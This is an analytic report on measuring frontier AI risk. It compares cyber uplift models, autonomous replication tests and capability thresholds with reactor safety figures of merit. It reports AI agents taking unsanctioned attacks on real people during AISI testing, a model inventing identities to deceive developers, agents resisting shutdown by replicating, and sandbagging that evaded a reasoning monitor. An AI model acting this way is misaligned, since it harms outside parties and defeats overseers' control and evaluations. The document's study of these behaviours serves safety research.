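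To add AI to their risk model, Murray and colleagues needed key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for what an AI model can do. They examined more than twenty cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple-choice or another AI model graded the answers. They kept Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from schemes that pay people to report them. Each uncertain factor in the risk model depends on the score from one of these two benchmarks.

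Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI system able to solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. After a discussion, they estimated everything again. Each expert had to make 50 such judgements per round, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, so the team did this for the small-firm model only. To cover all nine models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

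Using these estimates requires converting a benchmark score into a level of difficulty, and the conversion is rough. Murray and colleagues ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI system they knew of had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including rank 15 would take the total past 113. They therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

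Finally, a computer draws 100,000 random combinations of the estimates. The table shows the results from the simulated experts, with the most likely value first and the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| | Baseline (one multiplication) | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task in both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
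| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Damage per year | $102m | $103m ($8.8m–$1.75bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The baseline column is not comparable with the other two. Its figures are products of best guesses, while theirs are the peaks of skewed distributions. When skewed distributions are multiplied together, the result can peak far below the number obtained by multiplying their individual peaks. The fall from 6.4% to 1.6% therefore does not mean that AI makes criminals less competent, and the closeness of $102 million and $103 million does not mean that AI adds nothing.

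The other two columns can be compared with each other. The most likely damage nearly doubles between them, but in the late-2025 column alone, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The human experts also expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups gave nearly the same probabilities, but the simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, by up to 70%. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

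### Three kinds of uplift

The four factors let the modellers separate three ways in which AI could help attackers:

- **Efficacy uplift** is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it.
- **Volume uplift** is the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker with AI, divided by the same product without it.
- **Target uplift** is the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims. It has no simple formula, so the team compared paired scenarios, such as ransomware against small and large firms.

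Efficacy uplift is the same ratio that Hong and colleagues reported for their laboratory novices. Volume uplift covers the number of people who try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

With the best AI of late 2025, the chance of success rose in all the scenarios except data theft and espionage. Volume rose most for invoice fraud and data theft. The ransomware models showed no clear sign of target uplift, but the electricity-supplier models showed a possible sign, because the number of attackers grew faster for large suppliers than for small ones. Only the invoice-fraud scenario has an amateur attacker, so these results give little evidence about novices. They also rest entirely on simulated experts, except in the small-firm case.

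Murray and colleagues then calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in damage, which is the closest published work to ranking phenomena in a cyber scenario. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. Suppose AI doubled the number of attackers and raised the chance of success by half, with nothing else changed. The number of attackers would then account for ln 2 ÷ (ln 2 + ln 1.5), or about 63%, of the change in damage, and the chance of success for the other 37%. In their results, no factor contributed most in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker did not contribute most in any.

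That last result may depend on the assumption that people do most of the work. The modellers based their estimate of 150 attempts a year on the working days that a ten-person group could spare. If an AI system carried out the attacks, the limit might instead be the group's computing budget, and the number of attempts could become the most important factor. However, the modellers' simulated experts raised the number of attempts only from 200 to 215 or 250, citing the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure.

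Some of the results also reflect flaws in the method. The estimated damage from espionage and from ransomware against large firms fell when attackers gained the best AI of late 2025. The simulated experts argued that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges, which lowers the average even if AI has no effect. A comparable defect in the reactor program used in the CSAU demonstration moved the highest temperature from one phase of the accident to another.

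### Objections to the damage models

A common criticism of the models is that they keep defences fixed, when in practice defenders adapt. If losses rose sharply, companies would spend more on security, the easiest victims would disappear, and governments might step in. Murray and colleagues answer that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and that others can extend the models to include better defences. This is a fair defence of a short-term estimate, but it is weaker for estimates further into the future, and the column for AI that solves every benchmark task is the furthest ahead.

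Critics also object that the models treat the main factors as independent. More profitable attacks would attract more criminals, so the number of attempts should rise with the damage per success. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 100 successful attacks that each cause $0.5 million in damage and one with 300 that each cause $1.5 million. The expected damage is $250 million, but multiplying the average number of attacks by the average damage per attack gives only $200 million.

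The modellers accept that independence is a limiting assumption, but argue that representing the links would require experts to estimate even more numbers, and that poor estimates could do more harm than leaving the links out. The model already includes some dependence, because experts judge each step of an attack assuming the previous one succeeded, and each random draw takes all its values from a single expert.

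A more basic objection is that experts might give better estimates if asked directly for the total damage. They could then allow for defenders, profits and anything else they thought important, instead of working within a model whose structure they may not believe. The modellers say that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a question about total damage might lead each expert to imagine a different scenario. They have not yet compared the two approaches, and would like to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones. For ranking phenomena, though, the detailed model has a clear advantage, because a panel can vary its inputs, which it can't do with a single total.

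Some factors have no suitable benchmark. Murray and colleagues linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench, partly because it contains cryptography puzzles, but they concede that payments may have little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The team's models also assume that criminals have full access to an AI system's abilities, on the grounds that people can still get round the safeguards on frontier models. The team suggests adding the chance of getting round them as a further factor, without which the ranking leaves out resistance to jailbreaks.

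### Which figure comes closest to peak cladding temperature?

The number of steps a model completes on a cyber range, with a fixed token budget, comes closest to a suitable figure of merit. Like peak cladding temperature (PCT) in a reactor accident, it describes how far a specified accident has gone, and testers can measure it directly. Yearly damage is closer to the real concern, as is the public's radiation dose in a reactor accident, but nobody can measure it in a test. A time horizon doesn't describe the progress of any specified accident.

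A range also lets a panel check its rankings by experiment, which would be hard to do with the biology trials. Testers could halve the token budget, switch on monitoring or remove one of the model's tools, then see how many fewer steps the model completes. With 40 attempts per condition, testing twenty phenomena against one common comparison group would take 840 attempts. That is expensive, but it requires no human participants. Detecting effects smaller than a change from 30% to 60% would take more attempts.

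The comparison with PCT fails when the range has no active defenders. Engineers calculate PCT with the emergency cooling system working, to find out whether the protection is good enough. An attack on such a range is more like a pipe break with the emergency cooling switched off. AISI concludes from its April results that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network, but it cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The number of steps completed also has no acceptance limit, since nobody has shown that a model is safe to release if it stops at step 15 or unsafe if it reaches step 25.

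The link to harm is also unproven. Decades of experiments on hot cladding support PCT, but no comparable evidence shows how much real losses rise when a model completes more steps on a range. The damage models might supply that link, but the modellers have not yet tested them against actual incidents. As a rough check on the baseline, they scaled up the ransoms it implies for ten groups to cover everyone they believe to be in the business. This gave about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted in 2024. However, the check relies on their own estimate of the size of the business and does not test the effect of AI.

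A proper test would need records of both failed and successful attacks, and criminals and their victims publish few such records. It would also have to separate the effect of AI from ordinary changes in cybercrime. In the surveys that Murray and colleagues used, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell by nearly half between 2024 and 2025, so a 10% or 20% increase due to AI would be very hard to detect.

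## Can autonomous replication supply the figure of merit?

A replication scenario can start with the AI system itself, whereas the biological and cyber scenarios both begin with a person who wants to cause harm. Autonomous replication means a system obtains resources and runs working copies of itself without human help. It worries safety researchers because developers can switch off a model on their own computers, but nobody can switch off copies running in unknown locations.

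Any measure of autonomous replication depends on what counts as a copy. An agent consists of a model, whose weights are large files that the developer guards, and a much smaller program that sends requests to the model. An agent that copies only the program has replicated only in a weak sense, because both copies stop working when the developer cuts off access to the model.

### From component abilities to a working copy

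Evaluators split replication into abilities that they can test separately. In general terms, a system must obtain money and computing power, get its weights out of the developer's systems, start them running elsewhere and keep them running. Even then, a working copy is some way from harm:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt yields a working copy × chance that the copy persists × chance that a persistent copy does harm

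Each factor after the first assumes that the previous stage has happened. Tests of component abilities mostly inform the second factor, but their scores are only indirect evidence about it. Suppose making a working copy takes ten steps, and a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time when evaluators test that step alone. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% per step it would be 35%, and at 60% only 0.6%.

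The steps are unlikely to be independent, though. In the table, every step has an 80% chance of success on a single try, and only the dependence between steps varies.

| How the ten steps relate | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| Failures are spread out so that every run contains at least one | 0% |
| Steps are independent | 11% |
| In half the settings every step always works; in the other half each works 60% of the time | 50% |
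| Steps are independent, but the agent can retry each one once | 66% |
| Each run either passes every step or fails every step | 80% |

The third row probably shows the most realistic kind of correlation. A company with weak security may make several steps easy at once, and a more capable model should do better at all of them. The same component scores are therefore compatible with almost any result for the whole chain. Only tests that run the steps together can determine that result, and evaluators have to confine those tests to closed networks.

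### What replication tests have measured

The best-known trend comes from AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI found that leading models' success rate on component tasks of replication had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but cautioned against assuming that they would succeed in real-world conditions. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that AISI saw early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model showed harmful behaviour spontaneously.

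A model with an average success rate of 60% might complete six tasks out of ten every time and always fail the other four, so any chain that needed one of those four would fail. In 2025, AISI's benchmark for these abilities, RepliBench, showed a similar pattern. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing them on new computers and keeping them there. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the five models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat.

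The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 families, or 9 counting only the hardest versions. A pass meant a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on about 7% of single attempts can pass, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is a little over 0.5. The rule suits a regulator who wants to know whether a model can ever do something, but it is little help in judging a chain in which a failed step might alert somebody.

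Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) test several steps together in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They placed agents on a cluster of computers run with Kubernetes, a common system for managing online services, and told each agent to keep its service available while an automatic process kept shutting down instances of it. They recorded four milestones: the agent notices the loss, decides to counteract it, starts at least one new instance, and moves the service to a separate deployment that the automatic process does not touch.

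Liu and colleagues tested 21 variants of models. Fourteen of them reached the third milestone in at least 60% of runs, but only seven ever reached the fourth. Some of the contrasts are large:

| Model | Started a new instance | Moved to a separate deployment | Went beyond three instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
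| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks last of these five on the first measure but top on the second. The models that failed at the last step mostly kept expanding the deployment that was being shut down. A panel would probably rank an agent's ability to notice a failing plan near the top if it judged the scenario by escape, but would have little reason to rank it highly if it judged by new instances.

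All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten runs per model. If so, the 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70% runs from about 35% to 93%. The agents controlled the cluster from the start, so they did not have to find money or computers, and their assigned job was to keep the service running. Liu and colleagues define self-replication as including a copy of the model's weights, but an agent built on Claude or GPT-4o had no access to the weights, so it could not have copied them. For those models, at least, the test measured replication in the weak sense.

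The models in this experiment date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the evidence is older than the February 2026 publication date suggests. Newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, appear elsewhere in the same publication but not in the replication results. AISI's 2026 work includes SandboxEscapeBench, which tests one component of replication, whether agents can break out of the closed environments meant to hold them. At least that component is no longer hypothetical after the break-in at Hugging Face.

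In an earlier experiment, the same group asked agents to balance the load on a service and observed whether they copied themselves without being told to. Larger models within a family tended to replicate more, but some highly capable models stayed within their limits. A threat of shutdown could cause replication to resume even when it was prohibited. Liu and colleagues infer that capability measures alone are not enough, which is a reason to test the first factor in the chain, the chance of an attempt, as well as the second.

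### Is replication like core damage?

Reactor regulators use core damage as an intermediate state before harm to the public, and replication could play a similar part for AI. No nuclear or AI source makes the comparison in these terms. One attraction is that investigators can date and confirm the appearance of a working copy on an unauthorised computer. This would usually happen before the worst harm, so people might have time to respond. A panel that stopped its analysis at replication would also not have to guess what the copies would do next.

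The alternative, loss of control, may be much vaguer. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, describe it as a potentially "creeping problem", in which nobody can say at what moment people lost control. They also found no agreed definition. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could cover mishaps that already happen. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, there must be no clear path to regaining control.

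To sort out what researchers mean by the term, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. In one of their examples, a coding agent deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing.
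- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do so, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The other four scenarios are of this kind.

The boundary between the first two is about $1.4 billion in damage, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for counting a cyberattack on data as a national event, adjusted for inflation.

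Autonomous replication could belong to any of the three. If a developer finds a copy within a day and deletes it, the harm is small and the event is a deviation. If copies spread through hospital and port computers, the event is at least a bounded loss of control. Core damage can also end in very different ways, but reactor analysts can study the containment and estimate how often it would hold. There is no comparable evidence on how often people would find and remove AI copies, or on what the remaining copies would do. If the chance of serious harm after replication could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the same frequency of replication could imply risks that differ by up to a factor of 500.

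A more serious difference is that a large release from a reactor's core normally requires damage to the core, whereas people can lose control of an AI system that never copies itself. Stix and colleagues give one example of a system that escalates a military conflict until both sides bomb each other, which needs only the authority that people gave it. They also report a dispute over whether self-replication is strictly necessary even for the dangers that researchers group under "autonomous replication and adaptation". A low rate of replication would therefore not show that loss of control was unlikely, and a surrogate has to support that inference if regulators use it to argue for safety. The L-Reactor's engineers could rely on the onset of voids as a surrogate because voids come before overheating.

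The three degrees also have a weakness as a test. Stix and colleagues want to separate severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) from persistence (how hard it is to stop). But they used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so every scenario has equal scores on the two axes. Their graph therefore can't show a copy that survived for years on a forgotten server and did nothing, which would be very persistent but hardly severe. That combination matters most for replication, because replication mainly makes a system harder to stop. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic damage may not be the perfect proxy and that their boundaries are inexact.

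They also propose an intermediate state, the "state of vulnerability". Society is in it once an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. This state covers the military case because it includes authority that people hand over willingly. That makes it a more plausible precursor to every loss of control than replication. But it would be far harder to observe because, as the team points out, researchers have not agreed which capabilities are needed or at what level they become dangerous, so nobody could say with confidence that the state had begun.

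Replication remains a reasonable figure of merit for a narrower scenario, in which the harm comes from copies outside the developer's control, because that scenario requires a working copy by definition. But a yes-or-no answer would discard information. A continuous alternative, analogous to the burnup panel's neutron multiplication factor, is the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before somebody shuts it down. If this average is below 1, the copies eventually die out. At 0.8, one original copy leads to an average of five in all, including itself. At 1.2, the expected number of copies in each generation grows about sixfold over ten generations.

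This number would have a natural limit of 1, which uplift and cyber scores lack. It would also account for defenders, because faster detection lowers it. Staying below the limit would not guarantee safety, since a single copy could do serious damage before anyone found it. Measuring the number would require a simulated network in which defenders actively search for copies. The automatic process in Liu and colleagues' experiment only reduced the original deployment and did not look for the new one.

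### How often models act outside their task

This leaves open how often a model would try to replicate itself. One way to approach that question is to measure the share of test runs in which a model takes serious actions outside its task. That share measures a propensity, and it counts such actions whether or not they involve copying.

AISI came to measure it after an accident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the instructions specified which networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope, but AISI had given the agents live internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of the runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet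 against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the rest.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target relies on. It opened an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and tried to win over the volunteer who maintained some open-source software. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Seven months earlier, AISI had reported no spontaneous harmful behaviour in the models it tested, so reassuring results like that can go out of date quickly.

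AISI then built a simulation to find out how common the behaviour was. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how a second AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the surrounding network and the internet. When the tested model spotted a mistake in the simulation, the second model could go back and correct it. AISI used 90 scenarios for the main measurement. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a later study of the July incident, adds that in this type of test the model starts from a message describing its earlier failed attempts at the challenge. This lets the tester observe the late stage of a long task without running all of it.

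Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports results that AISI published in September. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

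AISI ran these tests with Astra's cyber safeguards off and thinks the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The 29.2% figure therefore suits a scenario about a developer's internal tests better than one about the public product.

### Why the rate depends on the test

AISI built its scenarios to elicit the behaviour. A model that has already failed several times has more reason to try another route than one starting a fresh task. AISI said its own design choices had to some degree "enabled the behaviour" in the July incident.

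The wording of the rules matters too. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally, according to Help Net Security. Astra had often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a clear refusal could not have affected them. It might have stopped some of Astra's attacks, which would have narrowed the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

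OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. The two findings are compatible, because a model could respect limits more carefully in everyday work and still go further than its predecessor after failing a hard cyber challenge several times. Neither rate therefore measures a model's general propensity, and a panel would have to fix the task, the instructions and the safeguards before using one.

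The measure would also have to define a serious action. A broad definition would not distinguish between models. AISI defines cheating as action outside the scope of the task, and found that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. If only a completed supply-chain attack counts, GPT-5.5 scores zero, but this does not show that it would never complete one. No attacks in 100 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and a widely used model may face the same situation far more than 100 times. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* offers something in between. It divides the behaviour into five stages, from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it. The share of runs that reach each stage would show changes in behaviour well before any attack succeeded.

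AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be simulation awareness, the possibility that a model behaved differently because it had noticed that its surroundings were not real. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises the simulation, r₁ its rate of attacks in those runs and r₀ its rate in the others. The tester observes only the mixture:

r = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

The quantity of interest is r₀, the rate when the model believes its actions are real. If the model recognised the simulation in a fifth of the runs behind the observed 29.2%, r₀ could be anything from 11.5%, if it attacked in every run it recognised, to 36.5%, if it attacked in none of them. If it recognised the simulation in half the runs, r₀ could be anything from 0 to 58.4%. The observed rate could be too low or too high, because a model might behave well when it suspects that somebody is watching,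 or attack freely when it thinks nobody can be hurt.

Testers can ask a model whether it thinks the target is real, or read its reasoning for signs of suspicion, but these checks have limits. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* leaves Astra out of one comparison because its awareness of the simulation was too high for confidence in the results. A more convincing simulation will help only for a time, because agents can be good at working out where they are. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which, despite countermeasures, an agent in one of its closed environments named the institute, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed part of the research timeline.

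The doubt remains even when the setting is real. Mythos 5 approached real people in July, but it had been told that it was taking part in an exercise. In a passage of the incident report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

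## Should the figure of merit be a capability threshold or an estimate of harm?

A capability threshold can supply only a limit, so a panel would still need a measured quantity to compare with it. Crossing a threshold is an obvious candidate for the figure of merit because developers' safety frameworks treat it as the decisive event, but it corresponds to a reactor's fuel cladding exceeding 2200°F. Engineers calculate the cladding temperature first, then compare it with that limit, and they rank phenomena by their effect on the temperature.

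Estimated harm is the quantity people ultimately care about, but no test measures it and nobody has agreed on a limit for it. Both comparisons with reactors are extrapolations that no published source makes.

### What lies behind the thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was still applying the cybersecurity definition in September 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls critical capability levels. The table paraphrases seven of these thresholds, with Google DeepMind's taken from the September 2025 version of its framework. The last column is an interpretation.

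| Threshold | What the model must do | What a tester would still have to fix |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Remove bottlenecks to cyberattacks, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | How well defended the targets are, and how often the model must succeed |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attack strategies when given only a broad goal | How many systems, and what counts as hardened or novel |
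| Anthropic, CB-1 | Give significant help to people with basic technical training | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace scarce experts on novel weapons | How close a replacement it must be |
| Google DeepMind, biological and similar weapons | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | How much harm is severe |
| OpenAI, Critical (self-improvement) | Produce a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months | What counts as a generation |
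| Anthropic, AI research | Sustain a twofold acceleration of AI research | How to measure the pace of research |

For the first five thresholds, two testers could agree on everything a model had done and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. The two thresholds for AI research are better because each sets a limit on a quantity, the speed of progress. If research ran three times as fast as before for half a year, and both companies measured speed in the same way, the model would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical one.

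The speed of research is hard to measure, though. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, and later models may not improve in steps of that size. OpenAI also calls this test a lagging indicator, because nobody can confirm a sustained acceleration until it has lasted for some time. Its leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", is not quantified. The speed of research is also not the outcome of an accident. Like a time horizon, it could help a panel rank only the phenomena that make a model better at a kind of work.

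### Cut-off scores in biology

OpenAI comes closer to the reactor arrangement in its biology tests, for which it sets numerical limits called indicative thresholds. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level, which concerns novices making known weapons. Astra often refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts each refusal as a success, to avoid underestimating the model's abilities.

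| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some of it with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Here there is both a measured quantity and a limit for it. Three of the four limits are based on the score that about 80% of human experts fall below, while the limit for the third test is based on the experts' most common answers. Astra exceeded three of the four limits, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. But the result on the third test depends entirely on how OpenAI counts refusals, and OpenAI gives no rule for how many limits a model must exceed to be treated as High.

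The weakness is still the link to harm, since a high score on troubleshooting questions is weak evidence of uplift in the laboratory.

The limits for the Critical level are even more tentative. OpenAI now uses four tests of biological design. It drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set the limits for three of them, and says each was difficult to set. Astra reached none of the four limits. For example, it scored 0.528 against a limit of 0.600 on a test of predicting which variants of a harmless virus would assemble properly.

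### How GPT-6 Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI's account of the cyber tests gives no cut-off scores of this kind, so the decision about Astra rested on judgement. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from several days of internal results and expert assessments. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold. The company released the model two days later.

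The published evidence varies in quality. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. This score deserves little weight because OpenAI suspects that Astra's training data included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. The benchmark also gives the model the flaws, whereas the first condition for Critical requires a model to find new ones.

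OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The strongest evidence comes from tests on widely used software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. It had up to 64 subordinate agents, the source code and standard tools. After 29 hours it broke through a browser's protections, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

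Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also ran ten long attack scenarios, which bear more on the second condition for Critical. Astra solved nine of them at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

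It is unclear whether this evidence meets the definition's first condition, which requires attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system, while Irregular's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. Readers could disagree about whether these count as "many". It is equally unclear whether the targets were "hardened", because those that OpenAI's experts described that way may not have met Irregular's meaning of fully hardened. OpenAI attributed its decision to the investigation as a whole, not to any single result.

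Calling Astra Critical was cautious and probably sensible, but a less cautious developer could have kept the model at High given the same results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on version 2, had already described the High cyber threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. Less than 17 months after publishing that version, OpenAI had a model that it considered Critical.

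The label also gives little information about models beyond the threshold. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave the same rating in November to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model. According to OpenAI, the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. It may be considerably more dangerous than Astra in the wrong hands, even though both are rated Critical.

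### A trigger for safeguards

A plant whose calculated peak temperature is above 2200°F fails the criterion, but a model that crosses a capability threshold may still go on sale if its developer adds strong enough safeguards. The capability threshold therefore triggers further action, rather like the 50°F change in calculated temperature that a plant's operator must report.

For a Critical model, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. It also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons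 for this work on safeguards. OpenAI then judged the safeguards good enough and released the model.

Acceptance therefore depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm is acceptable. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI does not say what refusal rate would be enough. The forum commentary on version 2 also described it as very unclear how much assurance about safeguards against misuse would suffice.

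### The case for a risk threshold

A risk threshold would supply the missing probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

Other industries already work this way. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries that use two such limits require operators to keep reducing any risk between them until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

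Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, mainly because risk thresholds refer directly to what society wants to avoid. A capability threshold can restrict a model that would do no harm, for instance because criminals have no access to it or defences have improved. Risk thresholds also let a developer hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same limit on expected deaths, whereas two capability thresholds might permit very different risks without anyone noticing. A company that sets an acceptable risk in advance will also find it harder to argue later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

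The main objection to using an estimate of harm is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and three others. AI is general-purpose, so the same ability can do good and harm. Setting a limit means weighing harms against benefits and the cost of precautions. Companies would also have a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

Capability scores share that last difficulty, because a developer can get a low score by making little effort to draw out what a model can do. The model itself might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do worse on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately got wrong.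 OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. These results don't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to. Still, capability tests are less dependable than they seemed in 2024, when Koessler and colleagues preferred capability thresholds because they were easier to evaluate.

Their proposal uses both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a model of how harm comes about to set capability thresholds at the point where risk would exceed that level. It would rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates could also inform decisions about particular releases, as one consideration among several, and could count for more as they improved.

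### From a benchmark to an estimate of harm

This proposal needs a model that connects capability with harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's general method, the one behind the ransomware estimates. It defines risk as a product of three terms:

risk = frequency of the starting event × probability that the whole sequence follows × severity of the harm

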